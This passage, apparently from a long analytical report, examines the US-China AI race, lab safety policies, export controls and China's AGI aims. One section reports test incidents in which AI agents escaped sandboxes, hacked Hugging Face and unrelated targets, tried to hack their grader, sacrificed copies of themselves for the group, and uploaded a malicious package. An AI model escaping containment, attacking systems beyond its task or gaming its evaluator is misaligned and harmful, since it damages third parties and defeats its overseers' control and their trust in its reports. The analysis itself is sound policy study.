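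Companies have used the race with China most consistently as an argument against regulation. In 2024 a website funded by Andreessen Horowitz claimed that SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan and invoked it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. In 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised over $100 million to support friendly candidates and oppose policies that might help China get ahead. Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn't Real* gives examples from the campaign for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the head of a technology trade group called "important in the race against China". AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0*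 says the idea of an arms race is a critical asset for American AI firms because it wins them support from their own government and perhaps others.

Several people who shaped the other views in this debate also had money at stake. Wang, then head of Scale AI, attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day took out a newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Two months later he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns governments against seeking a monopoly. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund after publishing his essays. It reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, which gain from the build-out he recommended. These financial interests are a reason to check the premises of their arguments, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

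The evidence is good on what companies said and what they stood to gain, but weaker on what officials would have done without them. The examples are also all cases in which somebody used the China argument, so they can't show how often it worked. The argument did not save the ten-year ban, which the Senate dropped in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. "Technology actors" is a broad category that includes foundations and researchers who were worried about catastrophe and had no product to sell. One of those foundations, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), is Transformer's main funder, as Lu discloses, and Hashim is Transformer's editor.

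### Nvidia wants to sell to China

Nvidia, by contrast, has an interest in selling chips to China. When the US government began to require licences for the H20, a chip meant for the Chinese market, Nvidia had to write off billions of dollars of inventory, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). The company has called export controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, similarly defined winning as a world that runs on American technology, including Chinese AI on American chips. Phenomenal World (2025) links this change in approach to American technology firms that had reached the limits of what they could earn under the controls.

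In January 2026 the United States approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, one of the best American chips. A government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power would have little reason to let a close rival buy such chips, so the decision makes more sense as trade policy. It supports the view that commercial interests matter more than the race, but those interests differ between companies. Export controls reduce Nvidia's sales and hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and Nvidia opposes them while Anthropic supports them. The fears about China that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has expressed would also explain his support for the controls, so that support can't show whether he is sincere.

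### Fear, rivalry and different rules

The events of September 2026 are a better test of sincerity, because Amodei's interests conflicted with his stated beliefs. He called for a slowdown about two months before his company sold shares to the public, and Altman and Musk agreed with him. Trump refused, citing China. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that company leaders only talk about China to avoid restraint. A sceptic could answer that none of them stopped on their own, and that a pause for everyone would protect the companies already in front. Company leaders were not unanimous either. In August Zuckerberg, whose company was behind, had written of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as Rendall and colleagues note.

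Lu concedes that some who promote the race are true believers with legitimate concerns. This concession is important but does little to weaken the argument about incentives, because an executive who sincerely fears a Chinese AGI still has to cover the same costs and face the same domestic competitors.

A stronger objection is that governments had their own reasons for rivalry. Abiri recounts that Xi ordered officials to "occup[y] the high ground" in core AI technologies in October 2018, before Anthropic existed and four years before ChatGPT. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, finds that state officials and policy commentators largely drove talk of an AI cold war, because they saw AI, with its military uses, as a matter of national security. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces how American concern about the misuse of AI in general turned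 into concern about China in particular in 2021 and 2022, and then into export controls. Axios journalists cited by Lu reported that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to China.

Security concerns may also have reduced companies' influence on US-China economic policy, according to several participants at a conference (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). Industry insiders helped to develop some of the government's ideas, so corporate influence and state rivalry overlap as explanations. But officials who already saw China as a military rival needed little persuading. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, for example, has said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment".

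Chinese companies also compete hard, but under different conditions. The Harvard report describes long price wars, thin margins and steady government support in strategic industries. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) finds that private firms produce most of the growth in Chinese AI, with help from subsidised computing power and an $8.2 billion state fund for start-ups, and that the government emphasises industrial uses. Chinese developers have much less funding. Zhipu, now Z.ai, had raised about $2 billion when Lu compared it with OpenAI, which had received $13 billion from Microsoft alone.

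Chinese developers therefore face less pressure from investors and suppliers than Anthropic does. This supports the claim that the commercial race to AGI is mainly American, though how far China is racing at all is disputed. It also limits what American regulation could achieve. A US law could relieve the pressure on OpenAI or Anthropic, but the Chinese government would keep its own funds, computing centres and plans, and could direct them towards AGI.

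## Does competition make developers less careful?

Investors, bills for computing power and fear of a rival's next model all give a developer reasons to hurry. It is harder to establish whether developers have become less careful, because researchers cannot run the ideal test, which would compare the same company with and without close competitors. The available evidence comes from developers' written safety policies, accounts of how they behave, and experiments in which volunteers play a simplified race.

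### What developers promise if a rival goes ahead

The leading developers publish policies that set out which dangerous abilities they look for in their models and what protections they will put in place. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, defined levels of capability and the protections that each level required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if the protections for the next level were not ready in time.

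Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep the risk of catastrophe low. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally". It calls this a collective action problem, because if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

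In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company said the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

OpenAI had allowed for a similar retreat in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It attached several conditions, and later described the framework containing the clause as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Tegmark was among those who responded when critics objected to the clause (Fortune, 2025).

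| Policy | If a rival goes ahead with weaker protections | What still binds the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | It pauses if its own protections are not ready, whatever the rival does | The promise to pause |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may adjust its requirements | It must confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep more protective safeguards |
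| Anthropic, July 2026 | It would "strongly consider" pausing | Its own planned protections, and public reports on the risks of its models |

The change at Anthropic was less abrupt than it looks from the first and last rows. As Brundage pointed out, Anthropic's 2025 policy already allowed some relaxation if competitors relaxed theirs.

In the 2026 policy, Anthropic also makes promises about "highly capable" models that depend on what competitors do. It defines these models roughly as ones that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. This commits the company to Aschenbrenner's idea of using a lead to make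 time for safety. If every competitor with such a model has strong protections, Anthropic will match them, delaying development if necessary.

Neither promise obliges Anthropic to delay in a close race with at least one careless competitor, because it then has no clear lead and its rivals' protections are not all strong. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader also cuts its precautions most in this situation. Anthropic can answer that a pause would do little good, since the careless company would carry on.

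These documents are the best evidence that competition weakens what companies promise, because Anthropic itself cites competition as a reason for changing its policy. They are weaker evidence about what companies do. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while others race ahead, "has not yet arisen". It also rewrote the policy partly for reasons unrelated to rivals, such as finding that fixed lists of required controls were too rigid for future models. The rewrite added some obligations, including public risk reports, which Anthropic aims to have outside experts review.

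### Testing times and a resignation

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time staff and outside testers had to check new models for dangerous abilities from months to days. The newspaper linked the change to pressure to release models quickly, while OpenAI attributed it to more efficient, partly automated tests. Both explanations could be true, and shorter tests are not necessarily worse, but a company with no competitors would have had less reason to shorten them.

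Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic as a researcher on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. In posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight, he said both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

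In the post quoted in Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives*, Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. In Katzke and Futerman's example, a government reasons the same way when it builds superintelligence because it sees leaving it to China as the bigger risk.

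He was more cautious in an interview with Axios. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he told Axios competitive pressure means "you have to cut corners". But he also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried about how the company would behave as the pressure grew, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

Coxon had little to gain by saying this. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. His account is good evidence of how people inside Anthropic think about their rivals. He said he had not seen the company become less careful, but four months is a short time in which to see corners being cut, and he worked on pretraining, so he may not have seen much of the safety testing.

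### The test break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision, broke out of a closed test environment and connected to the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to hack the program grading them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, citing an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR, adds that some agents sacrificed copies of themselves to help the group succeed.

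Anthropic and OpenAI announced break-ins by their models about a week apart, and Anthropic had disclosed four by 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic explained that it had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had also behaved badly, because they discounted signs that their surroundings were real. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta's and Google's models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

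These cases are evidence of careless testing. A company that measures how well a model can hack should expect it to try, and should check beforehand that it can't reach anyone else's computers. Anthropic failed to make sure of that. OpenAI meant its test environment to be closed, but it relied on barriers that were too weak to contain the agents, and they found a way out.

The break-ins don't show that competition caused the developers' carelessness. Amodei treats the Hugging Face attack as a reason to slow down but does not attribute it to a rushed release. Coxon cited it as showing the urgent need for American developers to agree on a slower pace, but did not say that haste had caused it. The news reports describe both the companies' rivalry and the break-ins but give no evidence connecting them, such as a skipped check or a deadline that a manager refused to move. In the Uber crash, by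 contrast, investigators could trace the disabled emergency braking partly to competition.

Similar failures at four competing companies might suggest a shared cause. That cause could be competition, or it could be that models became better at hacking faster than anybody expected, which would also have surprised a developer with no rivals. According to Fortune, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their tests after the incidents while they added monitoring. Close competitors were therefore willing to stop some work for safety, though pausing certain tests is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing the development of a model.

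### The appeals to slow down

Anthropic called for a slowdown in early June, and Altman said in late July that companies might have to slow down voluntarily to let society catch up. NDTV reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the US government to help set a deliberate pace for automated AI research.

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay in which he argued that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models about how AI goes wrong, and that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. He wrote that commercial incentives could drive a "race to the bottom". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries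 agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then try to reach agreements with authoritarian states.

Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators but left the limits on pace to an agreement among companies. Such an agreement would need the government's help, partly because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. Amodei was convinced that the industry had to slow down, but he did not announce that Anthropic would do so alone. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown would let developers do the safety work without giving up their commercial advantage.

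Altman replied the same day that he agreed and that OpenAI would accept evaluators too. Musk wrote, "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also backed the appeal, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Altman acknowledged that slowing down would be expensive, but wrote, "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", in a post quoted in Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*. He asked for the government's help with other countries.

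Trump refused, and called the danger of an AI takeover a hoax. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that if Congress hurried to regulate, "we will lose the race to China", so he wanted the companies to take the lead on safety, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). The companies had just said that they needed the government, so each side was relying on the other to act first, and both gave competition as the reason.

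Johnson's answer is fairly direct evidence that rivalry between states can weaken regulation, one of the effects that Rendall and colleagues warn of. The evidence would be stronger if he had otherwise wanted the rules. Politicians who dislike regulation have other reasons to oppose it, and China may be the most persuasive reason to give in public.

David Sacks objected to the companies' position, telling them that if their unreleased models were frightening enough, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He is right that no law prevented OpenAI or Anthropic from training its next model more slowly. The executives' best answer, given in Anthropic's policy, is that a company that slows down alone loses ground without making the world much safer.

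If the executives are sincere, the episode is strong evidence that competition sets the pace, because several people who thought their industry was moving dangerously fast kept going in the expectation that their rivals would too. Sacks doubted their sincerity, and suspected that the leading companies wanted rules that would hold back newer rivals. If he is right, the episode doesn't show that the companies would be slower without competition, because they never thought they were going too fast. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, takes a middle position. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked everyone to slow down, but he agrees with Amodei about the incentives, and calls an unregulated contest for market share and investors' money "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes".

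### Volunteers in a simplified race

Experiments can control what players know and what they stand to gain. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Domingos and Han, is one of the few experiments on a repeated race between developers. They recruited 338 people online, 44% of them from South Africa, and paired them. Each participant played a company developing a new technology and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round.

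The unsafe choice moved a player forward by 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more in that round. A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, with a 20% chance of ending after each round once that minimum was reached. The player who had gone further won 100 points, with ties split. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen the unsafe option, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

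The rules give the following average earnings to a player who makes the same choice in every round against a rival who does likewise:

| Maximum chance of a setback | Safe, against a safe rival | Unsafe, against a safe rival | Safe, against an unsafe rival | Unsafe, against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, each player does better by developing unsafely, whatever its rival does. At 60% and 90%, each does better by matching its rival, so they face a trust dilemma of the kind Katzke and Futerman describe.

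Before collecting data, Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, which they measured beforehand, to predict unsafe choices, but it did not. Both results make sense if players were mainly trying to guess what the other person would do.

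The patterns that did appear came from later, exploratory analysis. In the clearest one, when two players were level and one had just played safe, that player's odds of switching to the unsafe option were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just been unsafe. When both had just played safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant, and in one version of the analysis it was not significant. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, those in front were estimated to be slightly more likely to repeat it. The evidence for the finding in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is therefore weaker than the evidence that people copy their opponents.

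Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who gradually adopt whichever strategies earn most. When the risk was low, players who were always unsafe did best. At 60% risk, the most successful strategy was to start unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90% it was to start safe and then copy. The simulation reproduced the broad pattern in the human data, though it fit best when the simulated players often acted at random.

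The experiment is seriously limited as a test of whether competition makes people careless, because every participant had a rival and the same incentive to outpace them. Without a comparison group that had no competitor, it can show how people behave in a race but not how much more careful they would have been outside one. Domingos and Han also acknowledge that a player's choices depend on the whole history of the game, so the link between those choices and the opponent's last move may not be causal.

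The risk in the game fell only on the player who took it. If a real developer lost control of a powerful system, much of the harm would fall on other people, which gives the developer less reason for caution than the volunteers had. But companies also have safety teams, regulators and reputations, and they race for years instead of nine rounds.

Older experiments on contests come closer to testing the effect of competition, because they vary how the contest works. People often take more risks when their chance of winning is low or when the winner takes most of the prize. The size of the effect depends on the rules, the players and whether they have won or lost before. These experiments did not involve technology that could harm bystanders, but they support the general idea that a contest changes how much risk people accept.

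The remaining support is theoretical. Domingos and Han list *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, among several papers that model how uncertainty, information and competition can give states a reason to deploy risky technology or spend too little on safety. These models identify conditions under which competition would make developers less careful, but they can't show how often real developers face those conditions.

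### When competition rewards caution

Competition can also push companies towards safety, which Amodei (2026) calls a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His main example is hiring. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few people have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and that companies can adopt safety methods that a rival has published.

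Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, which justifies his company's existence, and he offers no figures. He also says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Outsiders can check one case. In September, Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, and OpenAI made the same promise within hours. By November, Anthropic had started working with the evaluators.

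Legal liability may also give companies a selfish reason to be careful, even in a race. Sacks argued that the executives' wish to slow down was not purely altruistic, since they would face enormous claims if their products enabled a really damaging cyberattack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet, potentially doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A $300 billion claim would be nearly four times Anthropic's annual revenue at the October rate and a fifth of its stock market value, so its shareholders have good reason to avoid one. But shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so liability gives no extra reason to avoid harm beyond that point, which includes the catastrophes that people in this debate fear most.

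The race to the top also seems to work better for some precautions than for others. In its policy, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's protection that is clearly better than its own, but only if the cost is similar or lower, and says it will not necessarily delay a model to do so. Evaluators, published risk reports and shared methods fit that description, but a long pause does not, because it uses up the time the companies are competing over. Consistent with this, the same rewrite of Anthropic's policy added public risk reports, which slow the company down a little, and removed the promise to stop.

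Amodei sees a related tension in his own strategy. The race to the top works best for the company in the lead, which can do more to raise the others' standards, but staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

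## Is China racing to AGI, and can the United States keep a lead?

Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson both cited China when they rejected a slowdown in September 2026. Their argument depends on what China would do during an American pause and how long the pause could last before China caught up. Researchers disagree about China's intentions, and estimates of the American lead range from two months to at least a year.

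### The case that China is not racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also worked on *When the chips are down*, wrote a 2026 book chapter called "The most dangerous fiction". He concludes that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence, and to lasting dominance through it, is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). This claim is narrower than the title suggests, because the Chinese government could want its companies to lead the world in AI without believing that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest.

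The main evidence is the government's plans for AI. The Greek news site Enikos, summarising New York Times reporting, says China's leaders give priority to immediate uses in factories, hospitals and classrooms. China's population is shrinking and ageing, so it will need machines to replace retiring workers. Patients in poor rural areas could consult digital versions of specialists from the big cities. The leaders also want to depend less on the United States.

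China's official plans mention AGI, but not as a goal with a deadline. Jacob Stokes wrote *Superpowers and AGI*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. According to Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), he finds that China is not currently pursuing AGI as a formally defined national goal, although the subject is becoming more important in its technology policy. In its Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030, the government promises only to explore paths towards AGI.

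Chinese researchers may also have a different kind of AGI in mind from many American developers, who expect rapid self-improvement in software. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* reports that Chinese scientists tend to think human-level intelligence needs contact with the physical world, and that a shortage of computing power encourages this view. Hannas, Chang and Chou, in *Wuhan's AI Development*, found that China's top state-funded AI institutes were testing this approach by giving AI systems values chosen in advance by the Communist Party and letting them learn in real environments. If Beijing does decide to race, ChinaTalk expects it to pursue something other than the purely software-based superintelligence that American labs imagine.

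Chinese leaders' public statements are weaker evidence. In July 2026 Xi said that AI should always be under human control and that its development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports. Leaders can make such remarks without changing policy, and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in cooperation.

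Beijing's decision to hold back purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips is more informative. A government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power within a few years would probably have wanted those chips immediately. Beijing seems to have put long-term independence first, and Hindustan Times' *Xi-Trump meeting* describes that independence as the centre of the new Five-Year Plan's economic strategy.

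In April 2025, ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* set out a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" over whether China is racing to AGI, and judged the Skeptic's case stronger, especially on government policy. It found no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI soon, and no centralised project to build it. Much of the best evidence for the Believer's case has appeared since then.

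### The case that China is aiming for AGI

Several Chinese companies now say they want to build AGI. Wu Yongming, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, told employees that the company would spend two years on systems that can improve themselves, an effort he called the "Touch High Project". He also promised billions of dollars for safety, including research into how AI makes decisions.

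Other companies talk in similar terms. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, which would explain why some Chinese engineers regard an AI catastrophe as a distant worry.

The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a research organisation in Washington, argues that outsiders misread the Chinese government's practical tone. The state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to turn breakthroughs into products. On this account, a company's pursuit of AGI is part of national policy even if no ministry has announced it. An article in The Wire China also argues that analysts mistake Beijing's focus on economic uses for a lack of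 interest in AGI.

Jamestown goes further and says the party-state now considers AGI both attainable and necessary. Its evidence includes Wu's speech and the launch of DeepSeek's R1 model, but a chief executive's ambitions don't establish what the government wants. American companies also aim for AGI with government encouragement, and few people would treat Sam Altman's speeches as statements of US policy.

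The Chinese state's large investments in AI show that it wants a strong AI industry, but the figures cover AI of every kind, including robots and factory software, so it is unclear how much of the money is for AGI. Economists cited by Enikos estimate that state-guided investment funds put more than $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. The government and state banks promised hundreds of billions more in 2025. By comparison, private investors put $285 billion into American AI in 2025 alone.

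Officials have also begun to talk about superintelligence, mostly as a danger. In 2025 China's cyberspace regulator warned that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence and compete with humanity for control. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China specialist Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. Neither warning came with a call to slow down, and some readers take the article as the journal's own view. In September, after American officials began saying "super intelligence", the foreign ministry said that China "respects the U.S. formulation". This is very weak evidence of official interest in superintelligence, because ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial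 Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) makes clear that the statement concerned Trump's new name for AI in general.

The evidence supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's view of the Chinese government but contradicts any suggestion that Chinese companies have no interest in AGI. There is no public evidence of a state crash programme to reach superintelligence first. Such a programme could exist in secret, and Stokes notes that intelligence agencies would find it harder to spot than a nuclear weapons programme, because its chips, data centres, power supplies and staff could all belong to civilian projects. But computing power is scarce in China, so a very large secret project would probably leave commercial developers noticeably short of it.

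Even without a state race, China would not necessarily stop if the United States did. In September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called American appeals to slow down "fearmongering", and Mint describes Chinese developers and regulators as unwilling to slow while American companies refine their models. Ordinary commercial competition would be enough to close the gap during an American pause. Beijing's intentions matter more for an agreement, because in the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, a government that is not trying to win has much less reason to cheat.

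### What AGI would do for either power

Stokes disputes an assumption common among supporters of racing, that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others. That country would have to turn the technology into economic growth, political influence and military strength, which takes time and depends on more than the quality of its models.

He describes five ways in which AGI could change the balance between the two countries:

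- It could speed up economic growth and raise productive capacity.
- It could give a country more influence over the information that people around the world see.
- It could provide new military capabilities.
- Its owner could lose control of it.
- It could have wider political consequences.

Losing control of AGI could leave the first country to build it worse off than if it had waited, and would probably harm its rival too. Stokes therefore thinks both governments have an interest in keeping AI systems under control and in talking to each other when something goes wrong.

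China might also do well at converting AGI into power, even if it develops AGI second. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that the main economic gains go to the country that spreads AI through its industries fastest. It points out that China installs 54% of the world's new industrial robots and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined. It also says the US military can take more than a year to certify a new model, so a better model might not mean better-equipped forces. These advantages matter less if AGI could automate factories and procurement offices as quickly as Aschenbrenner expects.

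Stokes spends much of the report on the possibility that China reaches AGI first, perhaps through robotics. The American responses he considers escalate much as MAIM's do, from diplomacy and faster work at home to military strikes. A newspaper headline presented this as a call to consider bombing China, and Stokes replied that analysing an option is not recommending it. He doubts that strikes would work, since an AGI might run in many places or survive as a copy. He is more positive about stealing the technology or reverse-engineering it. American intelligence agencies have not for decades been organised to collect such technological secrets, so he wants them to prepare.

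### How far ahead the United States is

In September 2026 Trump said the United States was "at least a year" ahead of China. This was a political claim rather than a measurement, and it helped him argue that the country was winning without the rules critics wanted.

Two measurements from the autumn of 2026 give smaller numbers. Both compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the best closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) uses scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and puts the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI looked only at cybersecurity and put the gap at six to seven months.

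| Estimate | Gap | What it compares | Likely error as a measure of the national lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, September 2026 | At least a year | The two countries in general | Unknown |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Six to seven months | Open-weight and closed models, in cybersecurity | Covers one ability |
| Raschka, December 2026 | About three months | The best open-weight model and the best public closed models, on general tests | Too small if American companies hold back stronger models, or if Chinese models do better on tests than in use |

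The last two estimates are compatible, since a model can be close behind in general knowledge and programming but further behind in hacking. Even within cybersecurity, the result depends on the test. In a September 2026 essay on a Shanghai news site, Zhou Li reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 beat both Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on a test of finding software vulnerabilities. In August, according to Mint, Z.ai said that it had matched Mythos's ability to detect security flaws. Anthropic had revealed the first version of Mythos in April, so if Z.ai is right, it caught up on that ability in about four months.

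Neither measurement compares the two countries directly, because some Chinese developers, including ByteDance, keep their models closed and some American companies publish theirs. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the closed leaders on Raschka's figures, so China is ahead in open-weight models. The comparison also leaves out unreleased models. Some Chinese researchers told the Wall Street Journal (in an article republished by Mint) that they still trailed American labs by "months or more", even though their models were climbing the rankings.

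The trend is less disputed. The Cipher Brief puts the gap at two to three months, down from more than a year, though it gives no method. Zhou also describes the gap as shrinking. Model counts are a cruder measure, because a country could produce fewer models and still have the best one. The United States produced 40 notable models in 2024 and China 15, according to CFR's *The AI Balance of Power*.

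### How chip export controls work

The United States has tried to protect its lead mainly by limiting China's supply of computing power. Companies need a licence from the US Commerce Department to sell China chips above a certain level of performance, and until recently the department normally refused. The rules also cover foreign factories that use American technology, which is why TSMC in Taiwan cannot make advanced AI chips for Huawei. Separate limits on chipmaking machines are meant to stop China from making its own advanced chips.

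The main performance score multiplies the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. Under the October 2023 rules, a data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for China, scores only about 2,400, but its very fast memory is especially useful for running a finished model. Companies can design around a single score because it can't capture everything that makes a chip useful.

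The government has changed direction several times since the start of 2025:

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues a rule limiting chip sales to most of the world, partly to stop China from getting chips through other countries | Tighter |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires a licence for the H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | It drops the Biden rule before most of it takes effect | Looser |
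| August 2025 | It allows H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue | Looser |
| January 2026 | It allows sales of the H200 in return for a quarter of the proceeds | Much looser |
| November 2026 | It tightens the rules on renting computing power in overseas data centres to Chinese firms | Tighter |

The H200 decision mattered most, because that chip scores more than six times as high as the H20. Janet Egan and James Sanders of CNAS argued that the sales threaten one of American developers' main advantages over Chinese ones (summarised in CNAS's *Sharper*, 2026). If Beijing let in the roughly 600,000 H200s that were waiting in Hong Kong, Chinese developers would gain about as much computing power as xAI had at the end of 2025.

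### Whether the controls have worked

Export controls have made computing power scarcer in China, which has about a sixteenth as much as the United States. The Wall Street Journal considers the export ban a big reason why American labs are ahead. In July, Xi complained about countries "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which the newspaper interpreted as a criticism of the controls.

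The effect on models is harder to see, because the gap has narrowed while the controls were in force. The Cipher Brief takes this as a sign that the controls are becoming less effective. But the gap might have narrowed faster without them, and nobody can observe what would have happened.

The measured gaps between American and Chinese models are only a few months, much shorter than a rough calculation would suggest. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, a developer with a sixteenth of its rival's computing power would reach the same ability about two and a half years later. The gap is narrower partly because American companies use much of their computing power to serve customers, while a Chinese developer can concentrate what it has on one model. Chinese developers can also learn from published research and from American models.

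Computing power may affect how many copies of a model a country can run more than it affects the quality of the country's best model. If so, the controls would have most of their effect once AI systems do a large share of research, because a country with 16 times the computing power could run many more AI researchers. The controls would then be more valuable in future than model rankings suggest.

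A drawback of the restrictions is that they have encouraged China to invest in its own chips and supply chains, as Hindustan Times reports, citing Fortune. China developed its own satellite navigation system and space station after earlier exclusions, although both took many years. Egan and her colleague Michelle Nie therefore recommend stricter limits on chipmaking machines, which would slow Chinese production for longer than a ban on finished chips. Zhou reports a widespread view in the industry that electricity has replaced chips as the main limit on AI's growth, which would favour China.

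### The dispute over distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains a weaker model to give similar answers. This is cheaper than working out good answers from scratch, and companies often use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Distillation is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing products.

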